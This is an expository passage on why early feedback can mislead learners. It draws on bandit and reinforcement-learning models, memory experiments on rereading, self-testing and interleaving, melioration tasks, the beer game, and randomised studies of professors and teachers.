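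### Why a rational learner can show the same pattern

Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, proved that systematic bias can appear even in learners who allow for the missing evidence, because they process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about. The bias arises because these learners have a stake in the results they get while sampling.

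A rational learner may leave an error uncorrected. Suppose a good option gains 1 point per trial and a bad one loses 1. After a poor start, a learner correctly puts the chance that an option is good at 10%, and one more trial would show for certain whether it is. That trial loses 0.8 points on average. There is a 10% chance that the learner then gains 1 point on each of the n remaining trials, for an average gain of 0.1n. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if n is more than 8. With five trials left, the learner should abandon the option, although one in ten learners in this position will be giving up a good one.

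Denrell (2024) also considers learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and so give less weight to small samples. The average belief across many such learners is correct. But if they sample more after a good start, most of them end up below that average, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. A minority with much higher beliefs offsets them.

So the hot stove effect isn't necessarily a reasoning mistake, but it can still mislead other people. Anyone who polls these learners and goes with the majority opinion will get too low an estimate. Denrell points to a related problem with online reviews. If consumers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews that could correct the old ones.

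A learner is greedy if it always picks the option that looks best so far. Language models sometimes do this in experiments described later. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when a greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior option forever, given a finite set of possible payoff patterns. This can happen whenever the set includes a "decoy", a pattern in which the inferior option has its true average payoff but is the best option. In the running-total example, a learner who has settled on the safe option sees a payoff of 0 every time. It would see the same thing if the other option lost money, so nothing prompts it to reconsider. If it knew that the two options' average payoffs added up to 1, it could infer from the 0 that the other option pays 1 on average.

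The chance of getting stuck may be very small, since the proof shows only that it is above zero. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports earlier proofs that greedy learners can fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples of each option.

### Working out which action earned a reward

When a result arrives only after a series of actions, the learner also has to work out which actions contributed to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, compare it to finding a way through a labyrinth, where most turns only lead to another choice. In a T-maze, by contrast, the learner turns left or right and finds out at once whether there is a reward.

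Arthur Samuel found a way around this in the 1950s with a program that played checkers. Instead of waiting for the end of the game, the program used its own estimate of each new position as provisional feedback on the move that led there. Denrell and colleagues use a modern version of the method:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[R + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the value of taking action a in situation s, and R is the immediate reward. The action leads to a new situation s′, where the learner rates action a′ highest. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of value one step later relative to value now.

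Suppose three steps lead to a reward of 1, with no reward along the way. The learner starts with estimates of zero and uses α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Its estimates change as follows.

| Times through the sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.488 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first time, only the last step gains value, because only that step brings a reward. The second time, step 2 gains some value too, because it leads to a situation that the learner now values. Step 1 doesn't gain value until the third time.

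Denrell and colleagues tested this method on a harder problem, equivalent to ten on-off switches with a reward for one of the 1,024 possible combinations. The learner could flip one switch per period and started each round from a random combination. After 100 rounds, learners with γ = 0.9 needed about 22 periods to find the rewarded combination, while those with γ = 0 needed about 192 because they had learned to value only the combinations one flip away from it.

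When the simulated learners credited the last 30 moves instead of one, their search times fell quickly over the first few rounds but then levelled off. Learners who passed credit back one step at a time improved more slowly but ended up with shorter search times. The first solution took more than 1,000 periods on average, mostly spent wandering at random, so learners who credited 30 moves learned many that had nothing to do with success. Anyone who compared the two methods after a few rounds would have picked the one that did worse in the long run.

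Always taking the action that currently looks best can also work poorly in problems with several stages. Fang and Levinthal (2009) found in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation* that this policy can be inferior even in the near term, because the learner's picture of the problem is incomplete. Designers can speed up learning by rewarding intermediate steps, a form of reward shaping, but a badly chosen reward can itself become a misleading early measure.

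### How the discount factor sets patience

When there are rewards along the way, the discount factor decides how the learner trades early ones against late ones. A reward n steps in the future counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. Suppose option A pays 1 at every step, while option B costs 1 at each of the first five steps and then pays 3 at every step. If both continue forever, their discounted values are

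A = 1/(1 − γ) and B = (4γ⁵ − 1)/(1 − γ).

B is worth more when 4γ⁵ − 1 > 1, which means γ⁵ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.87.

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.6 | A |
| 0.87 | 7.7 | 7.6 | A, narrowly |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 13.6 | B |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 280.4 | B |

Without discounting, B's running total catches up with A's after ten steps. The longer B's initial low-reward period lasts, the higher the discount factor must be for the learner to prefer B. If the period lasts n steps instead of five, the threshold is the nth root of 1/2, which is about 0.93 for ten steps and 0.99 for fifty. A discount factor that works well on short tasks can therefore lead to the wrong choice on longer ones.

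Patience doesn't help a learner that has never received the later reward. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.99 has settled on A, tries B at random on one step in ten, and has to start again from B's first step whenever it leaves. It must choose B six times in a row to receive B's reward of 3, and the chance of that is one in a million. Until then, B gives it only losses. Most people also favour the near-term option in experiments with delayed rewards, and Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Melioration as rational choice* that an unbiased learner facing the same uncertainty would too.

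### Why organisations favour near-term returns

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that organisations tend to drift towards options like A. They distinguish exploitation, the use and development of what an organisation already knows, from exploration, the search for new knowledge. An organisation needs both, but exploitation produces "clearer, earlier, and closer feedback". New methods often perform poorly until people have experience with them, so an organisation that judges by early results tends to keep its old ones.

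Success then reinforces the preference. The more an organisation uses a method, the better it gets at it, and the more it would lose by trying something else. Levinthal and March call this the success trap. Their example is Ford, which became very efficient at making the Model T but had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

Turnover among managers makes the problem worse, because managers may leave before the returns on their decisions arrive. Suppose a manager has a discount factor of 0.95 per year, cares only about results while in the job, and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. The manager's effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If each step in the earlier example lasts a year, this manager chooses A, but would choose B if sure of staying.

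Levinthal and March also use "myopia" for two other habits. One is overlooking the wider system. A firm can often do best by copying what others discover, but if every firm does this, there is nothing new to copy. The other is overlooking failures. Organisations promote people who have succeeded, and these people have on average been luckier than they should expect to be in future. Experience can also mislead people when failures are rare. People who work in nuclear safety may never see a major accident, so they are likely to think their plants are safer than they are.

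The argument is mostly theoretical, and the Ford case doesn't show how common the success trap is. Levinthal and March also describe the opposite problem, a failure trap in which an organisation keeps replacing new ideas before it has learned to use them. Most new ideas are bad, so more exploration is not always better, and they say the best balance is hard to specify. An organisation also has to survive the short run. A firm with savings of 3 that can't borrow won't get through the five costly steps of option B, however patient its managers are.

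## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the learners in the models above were simulated or hypothetical, but experiments can show whether early feedback misleads real people too. Experimenters can randomly assign people to different methods and test them both early and late. They can then see whether the ranking of the methods reverses, and be fairly sure that the methods caused the reversal. Psychologists have done this with ways of studying and practising. They have also given people repeated choices in which taking the option with the larger immediate reward reduces the later rewards from every option.

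### Rereading and self-testing

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared rereading a text with trying to recall it. They gave 120 students at Washington University two passages of about 260 words, one on the sun and one on sea otters. Each student read each passage for seven minutes. They then reread one passage for another seven minutes, and spent the same time writing down everything they could remember of the other, with no feedback. The students took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

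| Time of final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led self-testing by 6 points after five minutes but trailed by 14 after two days, and the gap was no wider after a week. Differences in ability or in the texts can't explain the result, because every student used both methods and the researchers varied which passage went with which. Extra exposure can't explain it either, because students saw the whole passage again when they reread it, but went over only the 70% or so they could recall when they tested themselves.

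A second experiment, with 180 students, used one passage and four study periods. The students also rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study plan | Times read | Expected memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
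| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The ranking after a week is the reverse of the ranking after five minutes, and the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.93. The difference between 56% and 61% is small enough that it could be due to chance. But both plans with a recall test did much better than reading alone after a week, and that finding is solid. Students who read the passage 14 times remembered about a third less after a week than students who read it three or four times.

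The students' confidence matched the early ranking of the plans. Those who only read were the most confident and remembered the least. Each student had tried only one plan, so none of them was choosing between rereading and self-testing, but anyone who compared the plans by the students' confidence would have picked the worst one.

### Performance and learning

The psychologist Robert Bjork explains such reversals by distinguishing performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during training or right after it. They define learning as the relatively permanent changes that let someone remember a skill later and use it in new situations. A score at the end of a lesson measures performance, so a teacher who relies on it is using an early measure as a surrogate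 for learning.

People and animals can learn a lot without performing any better. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors quickly dropped to about the level of the rats that had always found food, because it had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it.

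Performance can also improve without much lasting learning. Shea and Morgan (1979) taught people three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over small wooden barriers in a set order. Everyone practised each movement 18 times. Those who finished practising one movement before starting the next were faster during practice than those who practised in random order. On tests ten minutes and ten days later, the random-order group was faster overall.

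Sometimes the early measure is merely uninformative. Bloom and Shuell (1981) had high school students learn French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same on a test right after their last session, but the students who had spread out their study remembered more a week later. A teacher relying on the immediate test would have had no basis for choosing between the schedules, while in Shea and Morgan's experiment, practice speeds would have led a coach to choose the worse practice schedule.

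In a theory that Bjork published with Elizabeth Bjork in 1992, a memory has a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, and a storage strength, which is how well established it is. Performance depends on retrieval strength, while learning depends on storage strength. Conditions that keep retrieval strength high during practice, such as rereading a page or repeating one movement, can add little to storage strength. Bjork calls a condition that makes practice harder but improves later memory a desirable difficulty.

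A simpler explanation, based on the two-settings framework, is that practice works best when it resembles the later test. This fits Shea and Morgan's finding that grouped practice led to the worst performance when the later test presented the movements in random order, but it doesn't explain a result that Kerr and Booth reported in 1978. In their experiment, children tossed beanbags at a target, some always from 3 feet and others from 2 and 4 feet. On a later test from 3 feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate. Soderstrom and Bjork suggest that varied practice teaches people how to adjust a movement. If so, an environment can match the target setting exactly, and so count as kind, without being the best place to learn.

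Baddeley and Longman (1978) compared practice schedules for British postal workers learning to type postcodes. Workers who practised for several hours a day reached any given level in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better. The concentrated schedule could still be the right choice for a post office that needed typists by the end of the month.

### Grouped and mixed mathematics problems

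Most mathematics textbooks follow each lesson with a set of problems on that lesson. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) compared this arrangement with mixed practice, in an experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork single out as particularly striking. College students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. One group did four problems on one solid before going on to the next, and the mixed group did the problems in random order. During practice, the mixed group solved 60% of the problems and the other group solved 89%. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% and the other group solved 20%.

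When practice problems are grouped by type, a student who has just used a formula three times can use it again on the fourth problem without thinking about which formula to use. On a test, the problems are mixed, so the student has to recognise each type before solving it. Grouped practice gives accurate feedback on calculation but almost none on recognition, so a student can get nearly everything right without finding out that they can't tell which formula to use.

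The advantage of mixing also appears in schools. The Learning Scientists' post *Interleaving* (2021) describes a 2014 classroom experiment by Rohrer and two colleagues that used very different kinds of problems. On the test, students scored 72% on the kinds they had practised mixed and 38% on the kinds they had practised grouped. The researchers published a much larger trial in 2020, with 787 students in 54 classes. According to notes by Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, students with mixed assignments outscored the others by 0.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student with mixed assignments did better than about 80% of students with grouped ones.

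These trials don't establish why mixing works. Mixed assignments also spread each kind of problem over more days and make students recall methods from earlier lessons, and both help memory on their own. Soderstrom and Bjork say it is an open question whether mixing adds anything beyond the spacing it introduces. The answer matters much more for theories of memory than for a teacher deciding which set of problems to assign.

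### Why learners prefer the less effective schedule

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, found that most learners who eventually see the long-run result do not work out which method produced it. They showed 120 students 72 landscape paintings, six by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each with the artist's name underneath. For half of the artists, all six paintings came in a row; the other artists' paintings were mixed together. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students saw new paintings and had to say which of the 12 artists had made each one.

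In the first round of the test, the students identified 61% of the artists they had seen in mixed order and 35% of those they had seen in a row. The figures were almost the same, 59% and 36%, in an experiment with 72 students who each saw only one kind of schedule. A third experiment, with 80 students, tested whether mixing had only helped people remember names. These students had to say whether a new painting was by any of the artists they had studied. They recognised 77% of paintings by artists from the mixed schedule and 67% of those by artists they had seen in a row.

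After the test, the researchers explained the two schedules to the 120 students in the first experiment and asked which had helped them more. Although 78% of them had done better with mixed paintings, 78% said that seeing an artist's paintings in a row had helped at least as much. During the test, the computer had shown them after every answer whether they were right.

When the researchers asked 28 students how each artist's paintings had appeared, the students were right for 74% of the artists whose paintings had been mixed with others' but only 55% of those whose paintings had come in a row, which is not reliably better than guessing. The students therefore had a credit assignment problem, because they could not use their test results to compare the two schedules without knowing which one lay behind each answer. Kornell and Bjork conclude that students relied instead on how the study phase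 had felt. An artist's style seems obvious when six examples come in a row, and people take this ease as a sign of learning.

The misleading early measure in this experiment was the students' own feeling about their learning. Kornell and Bjork did not score the students during the study phase, and the test began seconds after it ended, so their results do not show a ranking that reversed over time. They do show that learners need both accurate results and knowledge of which method produced each one. A student who kept a record of how they had studied each topic would find it much easier to match results to methods.

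### When added difficulty does not help

Kornell and Bjork had expected the opposite result, with good reason. In a 1956 experiment by Kurtz and Hovland, people learned four categories of simple drawings. A "Kem", for example, was any drawing with a circle near the top. People remembered the drawings better after seeing each category's drawings together. Gagné had likewise found in 1950 that people learning to pair nonsense figures with syllables made fewer errors when similar figures came together.

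The paintings may have produced a different result because the styles were hard to tell apart. Kornell and Bjork suggest that mixing helps people notice differences because it puts paintings by different artists side by side. If so, grouping can work better when the hard part is noticing what the members of one category have in common. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and the older experiments differ from the newer ones in other ways.

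Spacing also has limits. Kornell and Bjork cite experiments in which its benefit shrank or disappeared when the second presentation paraphrased the first instead of repeating it exactly. They also cite a 2002 review by Wulf and Shea, which found that concentrated practice can be more effective for complex physical skills, although spacing works well for many simpler ones. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, recommend mixing most of the problems in a course, but say that some grouped practice might help when students first meet a new skill or concept.

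Self-testing probably has a similar limit. Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70% of a short, clear passage at the first attempt, so each test gave them practice at recalling most of the material. A student who could recall only 10% of a difficult chapter would benefit much less from testing and might do better to reread the chapter first.

Confusing lessons also lower practice scores, so low scores are not in themselves a good sign. A teacher can tell a desirable difficulty from an undesirable one only by testing students later. The reversals in these experiments are in the ranking of methods, not of students. Among students who practise in the same way, those who do well in practice probably tend to do well later. As in Baker and Kramer's example of the perfect correlate, an early measure can rank people correctly within each group and still rank the groups in the wrong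 order.

### Choices that lower later payoffs

In the memory experiments, the researchers decided how people would practise. Other experiments let people choose at every step, and their choices change what they can earn afterwards. The main theory of how people behave in such tasks is melioration, which the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan developed. It predicts that people shift towards whichever option currently pays more per use. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives their equation,

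dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂),

where p₁ is the share of choices that go to option 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the rates at which the two options have been paying. The function f is increasing and equals zero when the rates are equal, so people keep shifting until the two options pay the same or they have dropped one of them. The equation contains no term for how a choice affects later payoffs.

Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, used a task of a kind that Herrnstein and colleagues introduced in 1993. On each trial, a person presses one of two buttons and receives points. Let h be the number of times the person chose the long-term option in the last ten trials. Then

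long-term option pays 10 + 7h,
short-term option pays 30 + 7h.

The short-term option always gives 20 points more on the current trial. But each long-term choice adds 7 points to every payoff for the next ten trials, whichever option the person chooses on them. A long-term choice therefore gives up 20 points now for 70 later, a net gain of 50. Someone who always takes the short-term option earns 30 points per trial, while someone who always takes the long-term option eventually earns 80.

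A person who has been taking the short-term option and switches will do worse at first.

| Trials since switching | Payoff on this trial | Total since switching | Total without switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 17 | 27 | 60 |
| 3 | 24 | 51 | 90 |
| 4 | 31 | 82 | 120 |
| 7 | 52 | 217 | 210 |
| 11 | 80 | 495 | 330 |

After a person switches to the long-term option, the payoff per trial overtakes the old one on the fourth trial, and the total catches up on the seventh. Anyone who tries the long-term option once or twice and goes back sees only losses. Melioration predicts that people will end up choosing the short-term option, because v is 20 points higher for it at every value of h.

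This is a very pure form of inverted feedback, because every payoff is accurate but every direct comparison favours the worse option. Impatience isn't needed to explain why people choose the worse option. With a discount factor of γ per trial, a long-term choice is worthwhile if 7(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰) is more than 20, which holds when γ is above about 0.75. Even someone who valued a point four trials from now at only a third of a point now would choose the long-term option if they knew the rule.

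Otto and Love gave 78 students 250 trials each and told them to earn as many points as possible over the whole session, without telling them the rule. A third of the students saw only the points they earned from the option they chose. They took the long-term option 49% of the time, which is about chance, and earned 67% of the maximum. Another third also saw the points they would have earned from the other option on that trial. They took the long-term option only 21% of the time and earned 51% of the maximum.

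Students did worse when they were also shown what the option they had not chosen would have earned, although this information was true. After each long-term choice, they saw that the other button would have earned about 20 points more, but not how their choice affected the next ten trials. About one in five of them tried the long-term option once and never went back to it, a form of the hot stove effect. Nobody in the other groups did this. Information about the option not chosen would normally weaken the hot stove effect, but here it strengthened the effect, because a comparison on a single trial favors the option that is worse in the long run.

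The remaining students saw false figures for the option they had not chosen, which made the long-term option look better on each trial. They chose it 90% of the time and earned 93% of the maximum. This rules out the explanation that the extra numbers confused people. Students in both groups followed the comparison on the screen, so they did well when it favored the long-term option and badly when it favored the other.

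### Making the hidden state visible

In this task, h is a hidden state, a feature of the situation that affects payoffs but that people cannot see. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, tested whether showing people this state would help. Their participants chose between two robots that produced oxygen on Mars, with a payoff rule like the one above but a window of nine trials. Some also saw a row of ten lights, with one lit to show the current state. These participants found the better strategy more often than those without lights. The lights helped most when they made it easy for people to apply what they had learned in one state to the next.

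Without the lights, a learner who keeps one running average for each robot finds that the short-term robot pays more and has no reason to look further. With them, the learner can see separately that choosing the long-term robot moves the light in one direction and that both robots pay more when the light is further along. A learner needs this information to pass credit back one step at a time, as in the previous section.

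Partial cues are less useful. In *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, Zaval and Gureckis (2010) gave 180 students 500 trials each, with zero, two, five or ten lights. Each state had its own light in the ten-light condition. The five lights formed a circle, and the lit position went round twice as the state rose from lowest to highest, so the same light could accompany both low and high payoffs. Students with ten lights chose the long-term robot significantly more often than students with two or five. Students with five lights did no better than chance.

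The same study gives weaker evidence that lights are better than nothing. The difference between ten lights and none was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Earlier studies, including *Navigating through abstract decision spaces* (Otto, Gureckis and colleagues, 2009), had found a clear advantage. Overall, the evidence supports showing people an accurate picture of the state, but how much this helps seems to depend on the details of the display.

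In another paper from the same year, *Learning in noise*, Gureckis and Love found that noisy cues about the state made the long-term strategy harder to learn, while noise in the payoffs could help because it led people to explore more. A person who sees the same 20-point difference every time soon stops testing it, but one who sees it vary may keep trying both robots long enough to notice that the payoffs are rising.

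Sims and colleagues calculated that an unbiased learner would also meliorate, so melioration isn't necessarily a mistake. In everyday life, an option's payoff usually doesn't depend on a count of a person's last ten choices, and someone who starts with that assumption needs a lot of evidence to give it up.

The experimenters chose the payoff rule to create a sharp conflict between short-term and long-term rewards, so these results can't show how often people meet such a conflict outside the laboratory. Otto and Love compare the task to an executive who can cut costs for a quick profit or keep investing in equipment and training. The comparison is reasonable, but an executive can read about other firms, ask for advice and reason about what training does, while the students had only two buttons labelled "Option A" and "Option B". The memory experiments used short texts and delays of days, and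 most of their participants were university students. These experiments show that early scores can reverse the ranking of common study methods, but they don't measure what share of teaching decisions this affects.

### The beer distribution game

Delays can mislead people even when an experiment doesn't pit short-term rewards against long-term ones. The management scientist John Sterman showed this in 1989 with the beer distribution game. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe but can't deliver.

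Customers buy four cases of beer a week at first, then eight a week from the fifth week on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. This one small change typically causes huge swings in orders and stock. Players run short and order far too much, then have too much beer and stop ordering. The swings get larger further up the supply chain. In the games that Sterman analysed, teams' costs averaged about $2,000, roughly ten times the cost of about $200 under a simple, well-chosen ordering rule.

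Sterman attributed most of the excess to players taking too little account of beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 10 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the player adds 10 cases to each weekly order until the first 10 arrive, they will have ordered 40 extra cases, 30 more than they need. The surplus then costs $15 a week. A player who subtracted outstanding orders would have ordered the 10 cases once and waited.

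The early measure in the game is the current stock, which does not show whether this week's order was a good one. The week after a sensible order, the stock is just as low as if the player had ordered nothing, so the player is tempted to order again. Evidence that this was a mistake arrives only after several more orders, when it is hard to connect to any one of them.

Playing the game doesn't automatically teach people what went wrong. When Sterman asked players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising and falling. They had seen swings in the orders reaching them and assumed that customers had caused them. But customer demand had changed only once, from four cases to eight, and the players had created the swings themselves.

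## Randomised studies in teaching and medicine

Compared with laboratory experiments, randomised studies in universities, schools and hospitals are a harder test of whether early results mislead, because the courses and treatments are real and the later results matter to the people involved.

### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there take about 30 core courses and can't choose who teaches them. For each course, the registrar's algorithm spreads women evenly across the sections, then recruited male athletes, then everyone else, without regard to ability or professor. To check this, Carrell and West compared each real section with 10,000 randomly drawn ones and found almost no sign that more able students ended up with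 particular professors.

Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams at the same time. Professors share the marking, each marking the same question for every student, so an easy marker can't raise the scores of only their own class. During the study period, individual professors set no quizzes or assignments that counted towards the grade. Students then had to take further courses that build on calculus, including mechanics and aeronautics, even if they were majoring in the humanities. Those who had learned little calculus therefore couldn't be missing from the later results because they had avoided the subject.

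A professor's value added is how much better their students do than similar students of an average professor. Carrell and West estimated it separately for the calculus course and for the follow-on courses. A professor one standard deviation above average raised calculus scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 0.4 points out of 100. Professors' effects on follow-on courses were about as large. These effects are small, but each professor teaches many students.

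To see how the two effects are related, Carrell and West split the effect on later courses into two parts:

λ₂ = ρλ₁ + φ

Here λ₁ is the professor's effect on calculus scores, λ₂ is the effect on later courses, and ρ is the share of the calculus effect that persists. The last term, φ, is anything useful the professor taught that the calculus exam did not measure. If φ is unrelated to λ₁, then ρ equals the covariance of the two effects divided by the variance of λ₁, which gives −0.0004/0.0028, or −0.14. On this estimate, professors who raised calculus scores slightly lowered their students' later grades.

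The estimate is far too imprecise to establish a reversal, with a 95% confidence interval for the covariance of −0.0051 to 0.0043. Given the estimated variances, even a perfect positive correlation would produce a covariance of only about 0.0026, so the interval includes every possible correlation. The data do show that calculus professors affect later grades.

The evidence for a reversal comes more from estimates for individual professors. Carrell and West used a method that pulls estimates based on little data towards zero, and then ranked the professors. The rankings for calculus and for later courses had a correlation of −0.68. The professor who ranked last for later courses was seventh best for calculus.

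That correlation probably overstates the reversal. The statistical model allows for sections that do well in both calculus and later courses for reasons unrelated to the professor. When a professor's students do well in both, the model therefore attributes much of this to the section. A professor gets a high calculus estimate mainly when their students do better in calculus than in later courses, and the same gap lowers the professor's estimate for later courses. For a professor with seven sections of 20 students, the published variances imply a correlation of roughly −0.3 to −0.4 between the two estimates, even if the true effects are unrelated.

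The same caution applies to the finding about experience. Professors with more than three years of teaching experience scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than other professors on the calculus estimates and 0.66 higher on the later ones. These differences are not independent findings, because the two estimates are partly inversely related and a trait that goes with higher scores on one will tend to go with lower scores on the other.

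Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus scores and lower ratings to those who raised grades in later courses. This was true of all six questions that Carrell and West report, including one about how much the student had learned. The professor who ranked last at raising later grades had the sixth-best ratings.

Carrell and West offer several explanations but can't test them against one another. Professors see the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may keep closely to the tested material while others teach more broadly. Students coached for the exam may also overestimate their ability and work less in later courses. Alternatively, students with disappointing calculus grades may work harder afterwards to make up for them, which would make a poor teacher seem to have a good long-run effect without having taught anything useful.

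### Later grades at Bocconi University

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They studied the students who entered in 1998 because the university randomly assigned those students to a new class for each compulsory course. All the teachers of a course followed the same syllabus, and students in the same degree programme sat the same exam. The study measured each teacher's effectiveness by how well their students did in later compulsory courses.

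In the 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimate that students of the best teacher in a course later scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher than students of the worst. They put the effect on starting pay at about 1.4%, or 14 euros a month. Students who had top-5% teachers throughout their compulsory courses would start on 300 to 400 euros a year more than students who always had bottom-5% teachers.

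Teachers whose students earned higher grades in later courses tended to have students with lower grades in their own courses, and at Bocconi this relation was statistically significant. However, teachers there marked their own students' papers, and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies. The Bocconi result, though statistically stronger, therefore has more possible explanations, because some teachers may have raised current grades through generous marking, which the Air Force Academy's system prevented.

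Students also gave lower ratings to the more effective teachers. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received an overall rating about half a standard deviation lower, enough to drop from the median to the 31st percentile. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they weren't reacting to their exam grades.

Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which teachers divide their time between real teaching and coaching for the exam. A student's grade is

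x = μ·h(e) + (1 − μ)·c,

where μ is the share of real teaching, e is the student's effort, h(e) is what that effort earns under real teaching, and c is the grade that coaching alone produces. Students like good grades but dislike effort, so their satisfaction is x − e²/(2η). A higher η means an abler student, for whom effort costs less.

Suppose h(e) = e and c = 6. With a teacher who only coaches, students make no effort, get a grade of 6 and have a satisfaction of 6. With a teacher who only does real teaching, each student's best choice is e = η.

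| Ability η | Grade with real teaching | Satisfaction with real teaching | Grade and satisfaction with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

The student with an ability of 10 gets a better grade from real teaching but prefers the coach, because the improvement isn't worth the extra effort. Across the three students, real teaching gives the higher average grade, 10 against 6, but two of the three prefer coaching. If the exam reuses familiar questions and coaching produces a grade of 12, the coach's class also has the higher average grade, even though its students have learned less.

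Other evidence from Bocconi supports parts of this model. Ratings matched measured effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students, and grades were more spread out in the classes of the most effective teachers. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that their ratings partly reflect how they feel at the time.

Braga and colleagues also checked whether students worked harder to make up for a bad teacher. Their estimates of teacher effectiveness stayed similar when they controlled for students' grades in all previous courses. This makes extra effort a less likely explanation at Bocconi, although earlier grades may not capture every way a teacher affects later effort.

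### Schoolteachers and adult earnings

In American schools, gains in early test scores seem to go with better long-run outcomes. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school and tax records for more than a million children. Pupils whose teachers had high value added on tests were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would increase the present value of a class's lifetime income by about $250,000, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raises earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

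Nobody assigned these pupils to teachers at random. If children from better-off families tend to get teachers with high measured value added, they could have higher scores and earnings for reasons unrelated to teaching. Carrell and West cite the economist Jesse Rothstein, who found in 2010 that standard methods show large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' fourth-grade scores. Those teachers can't have influenced scores from the year before, so the methods must have been picking up differences between the pupils. But Carrell and West also cite an experiment in which Kane and Staiger found that taking account of pupils' previous scores removes this bias. The dispute continued, and Chetty and colleagues published a response to a further paper by Rothstein in 2014. The size of the data set and the range of adult outcomes make a real benefit likely, but the evidence that teachers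 caused it is less direct than random assignment would give.

A researcher who followed the pupils for only a year or two might have missed the benefit of a good teacher. Carrell and West cite one study that found 20% of a teacher's effect on test scores remained a year later, and another that found about half of the effect in mathematics remained after one year and none after two. Yet Chetty and colleagues found differences in adulthood. Test scores two years after pupils had a good teacher may therefore be a worse guide to the long run than scores at the end of that teacher's year.

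### Why the direction might differ

Whether test scores identify the better teachers depends partly on how teachers differ from one another. Suppose that a teacher's effect on the current test is q − m and the effect on later results is q + m. Here q is general teaching skill and m is how far the teacher favours lasting understanding over preparation for the test. If q and m are unrelated across teachers, then

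Cov(current effect, later effect) = Var(q) − Var(m).

The covariance is positive when teachers differ more in skill than in emphasis, and negative when they differ more in emphasis. At the Air Force Academy, the published estimates would correspond to variances of about 0.0011 in skill and 0.0015 in emphasis, which are nearly equal. Primary and secondary school teachers vary more. In studies that Carrell and West cite, a teacher one standard deviation above average raises test scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly twice the corresponding effect for calculus professors at the academy. If most of this extra variation is in skill, the teachers whose students score highest would usually be the better ones. None of the studies measured q and m separately, so this explanation is possible but not established.

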